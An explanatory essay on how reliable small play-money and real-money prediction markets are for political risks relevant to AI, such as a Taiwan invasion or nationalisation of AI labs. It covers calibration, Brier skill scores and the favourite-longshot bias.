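# How far to trust small prediction markets on political risks bearing on AI

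## What are these markets, and why do AI strategists consult them?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The price can be read as a probability. If a contract pays $1 and costs 20 cents, the price implies a 20% chance. Some of these markets cover political events that would change the course of artificial intelligence (AI), such as a war over Taiwan or a government takeover of an AI laboratory. Many of them run on Manifold, a website where people bet with points instead of money, and many are small, with fewer than 30 traders. People who plan AI policy still quote the prices. How far to trust them is disputed, and some of the evidence is only indirect.

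### How a contract works

Manifold sells two kinds of share in a yes-or-no question. A YES share pays 1 mana, the site's currency, if the event happens, and a NO share pays 1 mana if it doesn't. Suppose a YES share costs 0.20. A trader who puts the chance at 30% has a reason to buy, because they expect to collect 0.30 per share on average, a gain of 0.10. Buying pushes the price up, and the expected gain shrinks as the price nears 0.30. Somebody who puts the chance at 10% would rather buy NO at 0.80, which pushes the YES price back down. The price settles when nobody willing to bet sees enough profit in moving it further. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argues from this mechanism that prices can be read as probabilities, since anyone who corrects a plainly wrong price can expect to profit. How reliable that reading is depends on how ready traders are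 to make the correction.

An automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of each bet, lets traders bet without waiting for an opponent. A market can therefore show a price before anybody has traded. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) stood at 25% on 9 May 2026 with no traders, while the automated forecasting system that wrote its description had put the chance at 7%.

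Mana, Manifold's currency, is play money. New users get 1,000 for free and can buy more, and they can donate mana to charity but cannot turn it back into cash, according to *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026). Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version for a while, but shut it down in March 2025 to return to play money alone. People trade for fun and for standing among other traders. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) adds that people also want mana because it lets them open new questions.

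Anyone can open a market on Manifold. The creator writes the question, sets the opening price and closing date, may bet on the market, and declares the outcome, which Manifold's moderators overturn only in exceptional cases. As a result, the site covers a very wide range of topics, but most of its markets have stayed tiny. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) retrieved 194,347 markets that users had opened since 2021 and drew a random sample of 6,272 settled markets on outside events such as elections, sports and technology releases. The median market in the sample had 12 traders besides its creator, whose purchases totaled 1,542 mana, about one and a half times what a new user gets free.

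### Four political risks and their paths to AI

An attack on Taiwan would affect AI by disrupting the supply of computer chips. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced processors that companies use to train and run frontier models (the most capable ones), and no other country could replace that output quickly. Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024) links the conflict to the supply of AI chips through a series of questions on a forecasting site where people state probabilities without betting. AI governance experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised on the questions.

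Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses a Metaculus definition that requires China to deploy at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* covers a shorter period. A blockade could halt chip exports without resolving either market as YES. Manifold's *Taiwan-China Potential Conflict* separates blockade, quarantine and invasion, and lets traders bet on which will come first.

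If a state took control of an AI laboratory, officials would decide who uses its models and how fast it trains the next one. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the US government is unlikely to launch a new Manhattan Project and more likely to tighten its control gradually as security worries grow. In 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the government a 5% stake, a plan Patterson and Mallaby discussed in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that supporters of nationalising the labs had the momentum.

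A government can also hurt an AI lab without owning any of it. When the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the defence secretary's announcement barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argued that, taken literally, this would force Amazon and Microsoft to drop Anthropic, because both have military contracts. They also own much of the computing power Anthropic uses, so it could not stay at the frontier without them. Anthropic described the situation differently.

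Manifold has at least two markets on the US government taking outright control of AI companies. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* resolves yes if the government gains dominant authority over the company, even without owning it, including through steady and successful pressure on its chief executive's decisions. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers any leading laboratory and requires federal ownership or control.

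AI could help bring about emergency rule or a coup, and either could affect who controls AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weak points in constitutional safeguards, and that a head of state could place AI systems loyal only to them in the armed forces. A government no longer constrained by courts or elections would also face few obstacles to seizing an AI laboratory. A cancelled election would be an early sign of such a change, and Manifold's *U.S. federal government announces delay or suspension of 2026 midterm elections* covers that risk.

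Many strategists would welcome the last risk, an agreement between the United States and China. It could slow frontier research in both countries or commit them to common safety tests. The two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no joint technical commitment. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes an answer on a signed agreement that restricts frontier research because of extinction risk. Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* concerns a deal that could instead speed up Chinese development, in which companies from the two countries build a model together or Washington lifts its controls on advanced chips.

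The prices below date from the day of each snapshot, and some have surely moved since.

| Event | Price | Traders | Volume (mana) | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | 35% | about 1,000 | 560,000 | 19 April 2026 |
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2027 | 7% | 24 | 1,900 | 9 May 2026 |
| Military blockade of Taiwan as the first step, before 2029 | 10% | 5 | 48 | 19 April 2026 |
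| US control of OpenAI before 2030 | 21% | 88 | 21,000 | 1 February 2026 |
| US nationalises a major laboratory before 2029 | 23% | 9 | 1,001 | 13 September 2025 |
| Delay or suspension of the 2026 midterms | 5% | 42 | 24,000 | 25 March 2026 |
| US-China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | 6% | 10 | 2,400 (all answers) | 10 March 2026 |
| US-China AI partnership in 2026 | 16% | 18 | 446 | 9 May 2026 |

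The market on Taiwan before 2030 is by far the largest. At the other extreme, all the bets ever placed on nationalisation by September 2025 add up to the free allowance given to one new user, and a planner who copies that market's 23% probability into a scenario is relying on the bets of nine people.

The two invasion prices are consistent with each other. If the risk were the same every month, a 35% chance of invasion by the start of 2030 would mean roughly 11% a year, or about 7% for the rest of 2026. This doesn't show that either price is accurate, because both could be three times too high and still be consistent.

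### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Manifold's *Calibration* page gives the example of a group of markets at 70%, of which 70% should settle as YES. Likewise, of 200 events priced at 5%, about 10 should happen. Nobody can check the calibration of a single market, because its event either happens or does not.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The midterms went ahead in November 2026, so the March price of 5% scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. If the government had called them off, the same price would have scored (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025.

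A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 41.9% of the markets on outside events settled as YES, so 41.9% is the base rate for such a question when nothing else is known about it. The base rate for a delay to federal elections is zero, according to the midterm market's description, which lists the Civil War and the Second World War among the times voting went ahead.

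The skill score measures how much a forecast improves on always stating the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of always stating the base rate)

A skill score of 0 means no improvement over always answering with the base rate, and 1 means perfect forecasts. Someone who answered 41.9% to every question in that sample would have a Brier score of 0.419 × 0.581 = 0.243. Manifold reported an overall Brier score of 0.174 in December 2025, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.174/0.243, or about 0.28. This figure is rough because the Brier score and the base rate come from different sets of markets.

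The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date the question settles. It was a little over seven months for the midterm price and is nearly four years for the longer Taiwan market. The median market on outside events in the sample ran for 33 days from opening to close. A good record on month-long questions is weak evidence about prices on questions that take years to settle.

Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unlikely events happen, a base rate of 2%. A forecaster who answers 2% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which looks far better than Manifold's 0.174. But the forecaster has zero skill, and the planner can't tell which events to prepare for. Now suppose a second forecaster gives 11% to 100 of the events, of which 11 happen, and 1% to the other 900, of which 9 happen. This forecaster is just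 as well calibrated and has a only slightly lower Brier score of 0.0187, a skill of about 0.05. But the planner now has a list of 100 events that are eleven times as likely as the rest. When events are rare, a low Brier score is easy to get, and even a small gain in skill may be useful.

### Why strategists use the prices

The prices respond to news and are free to read. Manifold's chart for control of OpenAI marks a 15-point rise when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at the company, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on how soon human-level AI might arrive. He was arguing at the time that the national security state would get involved. The essay may not have justified so large a move, but a strategist who followed the market saw the shift without commissioning any research.

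Far more money changes hands on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two large real-money platforms. Asterisk (2026), a magazine, counted 2,821 markets there that help to monitor risks such as military strikes, epidemics and bank failures. Their combined volume was $3.8 billion, with a median of $82,000 per market. Of these markets, 199 were about conflicts and settle daily or weekly, which makes them more useful to a shipping company than to someone planning for 2030. Asterisk also found a few dozen markets on AI, including $25 million in volume on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date, and judged them too poor to inform decisions. Kalshi and Polymarket choose questions to please bettors, whereas Manifold lets its users choose, so a strategist who wants a probability for an unusual or distant event can open a market there and wait for traders.

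AI strategists consult these markets because there is often no other numerical estimate of a political risk. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected prices and forecasts as of 8 October 2025. Manifold gave a 13% chance of a civil war in the United States before 2030, while Metaculus gave a 4% chance of one before 2031, a period one year longer. Another Manifold market gave a 48% chance that Donald Trump's second term would end democracy "as we know it".

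A commenter who had once been the top-ranked trader on Manifold objected that the markets on the list were very biased, that long-running markets have problems of their own, and that questions often settle on something other than what a reader would expect. The post's author added more questions from other sites and moved a disclaimer to the top, but kept the prices, arguing that they were still "among the only public forecasts with actual numbers" and so better than nothing. But a planner who takes 48% at face value when the true chance is 5% would have done better with no number, so the prices are better than nothing only if planners can tell roughly how far off they are and in which direction.

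## Are play-money markets accurate in general?

Researchers can't measure how far off a single price is, but they can check many settled questions at once. In October 2026 Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead published such a check in the journal PNAS. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold, and the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts span ten years and twelve domains, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

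Overall, the markets were well calibrated. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time across the platforms and in many of the domains. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) quoted the abstract and commented, "Can't beat that." The abstract gives no separate figure for Manifold, but play money evidently did not make the site a glaring exception.

Good calibration also appeared early, once a quarter of a contract's life had passed and when most of the relevant information had yet to come out, according to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a report on the study by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint that appears to describe the same analysis, concludes from this that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is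 more cautious, and says that good calibration does not provide certainty about individual events.

### Errors by subject

The same study found systematic errors in the domains that matter most here. NEWSru.co.il reported that forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

A site can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about wars. Suppose a site settles 1,000 contracts that all traded at 20%. Of these, 900 are about sport, and 180 of them (20%) pay out. The other 100 are about wars, and only 10 pay out. In total, 19% of the events happened, so a calibration chart for the whole site looks almost perfect, even though the war prices were double what they should have been. Errors in opposite directions, such as those for conflicts and elections, can also cancel out in the total.

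The direction of the error is clearest for Taiwan. An invasion is a military conflict, so Manifold's prices of 35% and 7% are more likely too high than too low. A US-China agreement on frontier research involves both international relations and technology, and prices tended to be too high in both domains. Nationalisation of an AI laboratory is harder to classify. It is mostly domestic politics, so a planner can apply the downward correction for technology only if they count it as technology.

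The market on a delay to the midterms shows how a domain label can mislead. Election forecasts ran too low, so a mechanical correction would have raised the market's 5% price and made it less accurate. Most election questions are about which candidate or party will win, and one of them has to. Whether the vote goes ahead at all is a different kind of question, with a base rate of zero.

Neither the abstract nor the news report gives the size of these errors, so a planner has reason to lower the 35% for Taiwan but can't tell from this study whether to lower it to 33% or to 15%. The right correction probably also depends on how long the market has left to run, since *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that calibration on Kalshi varied with both the subject and the time left.

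### Why calibration is a weak test

The PNAS paper spread quickly online, and the economics blogger Decker (2026) complained in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is "kind of a dumb standard". Decker gives the example of a sports league without draws, where every game has one winner and one loser. A market that gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless, like any forecaster who only states the base rate. Another market might name the winner of each game with complete certainty and be wrong 1% of the time. Any bettor would prefer the second market, even though it is slightly miscalibrated because its 100% forecasts come true only 99% of the time.

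Decker prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same probability. Group k holds n_k of the N forecasts, all at probability p_k, and a share o_k of its events happen. The base rate across all the events is ō. Then:

- calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n_k (p_k − o_k)²
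- resolution = (1/N) × Σ n_k (o_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Calibration error is the gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it is highest when half the events happen and falls towards zero when almost none do.

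| Market | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every team 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Names the winner, wrong 1% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty is also the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. The skill score is therefore the difference between resolution and calibration error, divided by uncertainty. Decker's second market has a skill score of 0.96, and the first has no skill.

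The 100 war contracts in the earlier example show why both parts matter. All traded at 20%, so they have no resolution, and 10% of the events happened. The calibration error is (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.01 and the uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which makes the skill −0.11. Someone who looked up how often such wars break out and answered 10% every time would have beaten the market.

The split also changes the meaning of the early calibration in the PNAS study. Forecasts became more accurate as the end of a contract approached, but mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen, according to NEWSru.co.il. In other words, resolution grew while calibration was already good. A price with years left to run may accurately reflect how little anybody knows.

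Raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different questions. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Polymarket a score of 0.025 at 24 hours before the end. It cites scores of 0.15 to 0.20 on geopolitical questions for superforecasters, generalists selected for their top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters had harder questions, and many outcomes are close to settled a day before the end, so the gap does not mean they were six times worse. Skill scores partly correct for this by adjusting for the base rate, but questions with the same base rate can still differ a lot in difficulty.

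Decker also compared the markets with other forecasts of the same events, which is a harder test than calibration. The markets consistently beat the alternatives, except in sport, where the alternative was the betting market. In geopolitics they also beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. So at least some prediction markets have resolution as well as calibration. Decker could not say how much the markets had added to public knowledge, because nobody knows which forecasts people would have used otherwise.

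### Does money matter?

Defenders of Kalshi and Polymarket often credit the markets' accuracy to the money at stake. If they are right, Manifold's prices deserve much less trust, because its traders bet with play money.

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency tried to set up a prediction market on geopolitical events, and Congress was outraged at the idea of wagers on national security. Defenders of the plan, including the economist Justin Wolfers, argued that forecasting needed real money. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, challenged Wolfers to compare play-money and real-money markets, with a bottle of wine for the winner. The computer scientist David Pennock joined them to carry out the comparison, and they published the results in 2004.

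*Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes a study of more than 200 American football games over a full season. The researchers compared prices on NewsFutures, a play-money market, with those on TradeSports, then the largest real-money prediction market operating in the United States. They also entered both markets in a forecasting contest against 1,947 individuals. From the first week, both markets were ahead of 84% of the individuals. After the Super Bowl, the play-money market ranked sixth and the real-money market eighth.

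The result supports a weaker claim than Servan-Schreiber's conclusion that money "did not matter at all". The two markets ranked too close together near the top of such a long table to tell which was more accurate, and one season of football can't rule out a modest advantage for either. Football is also an easy subject for a play-money market because information about the teams is plentiful and traders learn every week whether they were right, which traders on an invasion of Taiwan by 2030 do not.

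Stronger evidence comes from Hypermind, a play-money market that Servan-Schreiber launched in 2014. The company sells such markets, so its founder has a commercial interest in finding them accurate. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, July 2026) covers 1,141 settled markets and 981,180 trades over twelve years. About 70% of the markets were on elections and geopolitics and another 21% on economics and business, so they are far closer to an AI strategist's questions than football is.

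Hypermind was well calibrated. When its trades were sorted by price into bands five percentage points wide, the average gap between the price and how often the predicted outcomes happened was just under one point. Its forecasts also had skill, which answers Decker's objection. The company measures skill against a forecaster who gives every outcome the same chance, and Hypermind's two-outcome markets scored 50.2% on that measure.

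The base rate is a fairer benchmark, and the report has enough data to calculate it for the yes-or-no questions, which made up 76% of the two-outcome markets. Of these, 38% settled as YES. Always answering 38% would give a Brier score of 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236, while Hypermind scored 0.111 on the same scale. Its skill was 1 − 0.111/0.236, or about 0.53. Manifold's was roughly 0.28. The difference may come from the traders, the questions or when each site takes its score, so it would be rash to call Hypermind twice as good.

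Servan-Schreiber then compared Hypermind with the two large real-money platforms. The report calculates Brier scores from 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets on events of general interest, each scored halfway through its duration. Sports markets had the worst scores on both platforms and Hypermind has few of them, so the report also recalculates the two platforms' averages using Hypermind's mix of subjects. The calibration figures cover far more markets, including 347,373 from Kalshi.

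| Measure (lower is better) | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, own mix of subjects | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Brier score, Hypermind's mix of subjects | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Average calibration error, percentage points | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The platforms did not list the same questions, and the report claims only that Hypermind is in the same range as the other two. That seems fair for the Brier scores. Hypermind's 0.119 treats each candidate in a many-sided race as a separate forecast, which can make a market look more accurate because most of those candidates have little chance of winning. But its two-outcome markets alone score about 0.125, averaged over the full time they were open, so counting candidates separately can't have improved the score much.

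The calibration comparison is weaker. Servan-Schreiber justifies comparing such different sets of markets by calling calibration an "intrinsic property of the platform". But calibration varied by subject in the PNAS study, which suggests that a platform's average depends on which markets it lists. Kalshi is an extreme case, with 88% of its markets in the comparison priced between 45% and 50% at their midpoint. Many of these were short, recurring contracts designed to be close to a coin toss, so good calibration on them is no evidence of good calibration on questions about war. Hypermind's calibration error is smaller than its margin of error, so it can't be distinguished from a perfectly calibrated market. But the sample is also too small to rule out an error of a percentage point or two, which is trivial at a price of 50% and serious at a price of 3%.

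Servan-Schreiber also tracked Hypermind daily on four political surprises of 2016 and 2017: Brexit, Donald Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's victory in France. Hypermind was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, both real-money markets. Four events are a very small sample, and they were all surprises. A market that is less sure of the expected result scores better when there is a surprise, but worse when the expected result happens.

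Hypermind differs from Manifold in ways that probably help it. Everybody starts with the same amount of play money and can't top it up, so poor forecasters run out and good ones gain influence. On Manifold, a trader who loses everything can buy more mana. Hypermind also gives its best traders real money, a few thousand euros in prizes each year and €72,000 in total. The company chooses the questions rather than leaving that to users, and most were contested enough that a good forecaster could do much better than guessing.

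Decker tested whether adding money to a market makes it more accurate, using Polymarket's records of which markets each trader bets on. Traders who win a bet tend to spend the winnings in markets they already follow. Suppose two people backed different sides in the 2024 election, and one also traded on New York's weather while the other traded on basketball. The election result then sent new money to one of those subjects rather than the other, for reasons unrelated to either. Decker found that these windfalls didn't change prices in the short run, so they didn't change accuracy either. As Decker says, the prospect of a large market may still lead people to invest in better forecasts beforehand. The result also doesn't cover markets with hardly any money in them, because Polymarket already had traders who could correct a careless bet.

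Given these comparisons, play money alone is a poor reason to dismiss a price, though most of the comparisons come from a man who founds play-money markets. A play-money market can match the real-money platforms on political questions if it selects good forecasters and gives them something to win, but Manifold does less of both.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 tested real-money markets against polls and statistical models, and the first reports favoured the markets. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, wrote the next day that markets had largely outperformed late polls in picking the winners of several key races. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) said they had predicted the national result correctly. But days earlier, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) had quoted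 the Wall Street Journal on big surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

Counting how often a market picks the winner and comparing it with late polls are both weak tests of its probabilities. Counting winners treats a market as right whether it gave the winner 51% or 95%, and as wrong when an outcome it put at 20% happens, even though such outcomes should happen one time in five. Late polls are a weak benchmark because they measure how people intend to vote and don't forecast who will win.

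The New York Times compared prediction markets with a better benchmark, the election forecasts that turn polls and other indicators into odds. Its statistical analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than these forecasts for most of the race, but did better as Election Day approached and the polls and forecasts became stale. This fits with the markets' good results against late polls, since traders could react to news from the last days that came too late for the previous week's polls.

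In an earlier comparison, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) found that the market's advantage over statistical models depended on how much attention a race received. They tested each model by imagining a trader who believes it and bets on the market accordingly. If the trader makes a profit, the model contained information that the price did not reflect. None of the models beat the market on the headline contract, but some beat it convincingly on less visible races.

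Election traders have a large advantage over people who bet on a takeover of OpenAI, because they can read polls and forecasting models first. For most of the midterm race, a trader who copied a good forecast would have done about as well as the market. Nobody publishes weekly polls on whether the government will nationalise an AI lab, so traders on that question have no good forecast to copy. The markets' advantage over forecasts late in the race is also little help to a strategist, who has to plan years before the question settles.

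### A market with fifteen traders

Fifteen people trading in a Manifold market might put a 12% chance on the US government taking over an AI laboratory within three years.

The finding that Manifold is well calibrated applies in part to the takeover market. Most Manifold markets are about as small, so they make up most of any large sample unless researchers screen them out, and if their prices were wildly wrong, the site's overall record would show it. But the typical Manifold market runs for only about a month, and around two in five settle as YES. The takeover market runs for much longer and is much less likely to settle as YES.

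Hypermind's record is less applicable to small markets. Its markets averaged about 860 trades each, so the record shows that a busy market can be accurate without real money, but not that a quiet one can. The races in which Sethi and colleagues found that models beat market prices are a closer parallel, and they suggest that prices are easier to beat where fewer people are looking. But that comparison is based on the races' visibility, not the number of traders, and Decker found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate. People may trade more on questions that are harder to forecast, which would hide any benefit from the extra trading.

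The errors by subject probably carry over to small markets. Small markets have no obvious feature that would stop traders from overestimating the chance of wars or technological change, and they have fewer people to correct those errors. A fifteen-trader price on a Taiwan blockade is therefore probably too high, though by an unknown amount. The case is weaker for the takeover market, because its subject is only partly technology.

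Skill can't be assumed to carry over to markets of this kind without a separate test, which would need many markets. Suppose a researcher found 50 unrelated ones, all at 12%. If the prices were right, about six of the events should happen, and if the true chance were half as high, about three. But even if the prices were right, three or fewer would happen about 13% of the time, so after waiting three years for all 50 markets to settle, the researcher might still not know whether the prices had been double the true chance.

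## Do markets put unlikely political events too high?

Betting markets often price unlikely events too high and likely ones too low. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias (a longshot is a horse with little chance of winning). It could affect many of the prices an AI strategist looks up, because most of the events are unlikely, such as the delay to the midterms, which was priced at 5% on Manifold.

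An error of one or two percentage points is large when a contract costs only a few cents. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, give the example of a contract that costs 5 cents and pays out 3% of the time. Its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, and a planner who reads the price as a probability overstates the risk by two-thirds. A 95-cent contract that pays out 98% of the time is underpriced by three points, but its buyers gain only about 3% on average.

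Some markets don't have the bias. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites research that found the reverse in betting on American baseball and ice hockey, where longshots were priced too low. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier work that found no bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange known for its election markets. So the bias has to be measured on each kind of market, and most recent measurements come from Polymarket and Kalshi.

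### Cheap contracts on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They took the purchases at prices below 10 cents and calculated what each buyer would have earned by holding the contract until it settled. If the prices were right, gains and losses would roughly cancel out. The result depended on how they took the average:

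| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

The sign changes because Polymarket groups related contracts under one event. The 2024 presidential election was one event with a separate contract for each candidate, and the largest event in the data has 144 contracts. Averaging over contracts counts that event up to 144 times, while averaging over events counts it once.

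Suppose nine events have one cheap contract each, on which buyers earn 10%, and a tenth event has 11 cheap contracts, on which buyers lose 20%. The average return over the 20 contracts is (9 × 10 − 11 × 20) ÷ 20 = −6.5%, but the average over the ten events is (9 × 10 − 20) ÷ 10 = +7%. If the tenth event also attracted 90% of the money, the return per dollar would be 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 = −17%.

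The real data follow much the same pattern. Cheap contracts did worst in the largest events, losing 34% on average where an event had 26 or more contracts. Separately, the loss per dollar was heavy because people spent the most on longshots in events where longshots did badly. A few events account for much of that loss, which falls from 19.3% to 10.6% without the ten largest.

The average over events seems the best guide for a strategist, because a market on nationalising an AI lab is one event with one contract. On that average, prices below 10 cents were not too high. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of contracts below 20 cents lost 4.9% on the same average. When every contract counted equally, prices were too high at every level from 4 cents to just under 50. The gap was widest between 35 and 40 cents, where contracts paid out about six percentage points less often than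 their prices implied. Manifold's 35% probability of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 falls in that range. Below 4 cents, the errors were small and had no consistent direction.

Political contracts had a clearer bias than the platform as a whole. Purchases below 10 cents lost an average of 16% when every contract counted equally and 46% when contracts were weighted by dollars, and neither confidence interval includes zero. The breakdown by subject gives only these two averages. Grouping contracts by event might shrink or reverse the political result too.

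### Political prices by horizon

Le measured the bias across most of the price range, separately for each subject and horizon. The political data include 4.9 million trades on Kalshi and 45.7 million on Polymarket, up to the end of 2025.

The method works with odds. A price of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. For each group of trades Le estimated a slope, b, that turns the odds implied by the price into odds that match how often the events happened:

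true odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

The full formula also multiplies the result by a constant, which on average is close to 1 for politics on Kalshi. A slope of 1 means that prices are accurate, and a higher slope means that they are too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot bias. For political trades on Kalshi made more than a month before the market ended, the slope was 1.73. At that slope, a price of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 1 to 19^1.73, or about 1 to 163, which is a chance of 0.6%.

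Le's slopes give the following probabilities for political contracts, leaving out the constant:

| Price | Kalshi, 1–2 days before the end | Kalshi, a week to a month | Kalshi, over a month | Polymarket, a week to a month | Polymarket, over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 18% |
| 35% | 28% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 34% |
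| 70% | 78% | 83% | 81% | 80% | 71% |

Le also found, without relying on this formula, that political contracts priced at 75 cents on Kalshi paid out about 89% of the time, compared with 78% for sports contracts.

At horizons of more than a month, which matter most to strategists, Kalshi's low political prices were several times too high, while Polymarket's were nearly right. Older evidence is closer to the Kalshi result. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably accurate shortly before a market ended but had a significant favourite-longshot bias for events further off. But Polymarket had nine times as many political trades as Kalshi, so its result is hard to dismiss.

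The slope also varies with the type of political question. On Kalshi, it ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College, depending on the horizon, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration, which are closer in subject to a government takeover of OpenAI. At a slope of 0.54, a price of 5% would mean a chance of 17%, so the price may be far too low for some questions about government action.

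Bürgi and colleagues found a milder bias in Kalshi's political prices. They used prices from the last ten days of 46,282 contracts. Across all subjects, people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, including fees. For politics, the researchers fitted a straight line to the gap between price and outcome, which implies that a YES contract at 5 cents paid out about 3.2% of the time. The line also implies that YES prices were too high up to 87 cents, so traders seem to have overestimated the chance of likely events as well as unlikely ones.

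Part of the difference may come from how the studies weight contracts. Le counted every trade, so heavily traded election contracts probably dominate the political results, whereas Bürgi and colleagues used at most one price per contract per day.

| Source | Data | Chance implied by a political price of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Le | Kalshi, over a month before the end | 0.6% |
| Le | Polymarket, over a month before the end | 4.0% |
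| Bürgi and colleagues | Kalshi, last ten days | 3.2% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Polymarket, every dollar equal | 2.7% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Polymarket, every contract equal | 4.2% |

The estimates in the last two rows are rough, because they apply the average loss on all political purchases below 10 cents to a price of exactly 5 cents. All five estimates are below 5%, which is consistent with the overestimation of conflict in the PNAS study, but the highest is seven times the lowest. A planner has good reason to lower a 5% political price to about 3%, but could also defend lowering it only to 4%.

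### Does Manifold have the same bias?

These estimates all come from exchanges where people bet real money. There is less evidence on Manifold, and some of it suggests that prices there are too high for likely events as well as unlikely ones. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "Yes bias" but accepts that the site's calibration is good by human standards.

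*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a forum post based on the site's settled yes-or-no markets, reported that prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, 6 points too high halfway through its life and 1 point too high three days before it settled. The author then withdrew the post because a reader had noticed that the analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders. Nobody could have known which markets those would be when the early prices appeared.

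The first of those filters probably exaggerated the error. Markets that settle within days often do so because the event happened, so leaving them out removes YES results and makes the remaining prices look too high. The sample also contained 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which settled as YES. They are better evidence of people's optimism about their own plans than of how people forecast war.

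In *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*, a forum discussion, one commenter found Manifold almost perfectly calibrated halfway through its markets. The discussion also explains how averaging each market's price over its whole life can make accurate prices look biased. Suppose every market stands at 50% for the first half of its life, then news moves it to 0% or 100%, where it stays. The average prices are 25% and 75%, but none of the events at 25% happen and all of those at 75% do. The averages are therefore much too close to 50%, even though the price was right at every moment.

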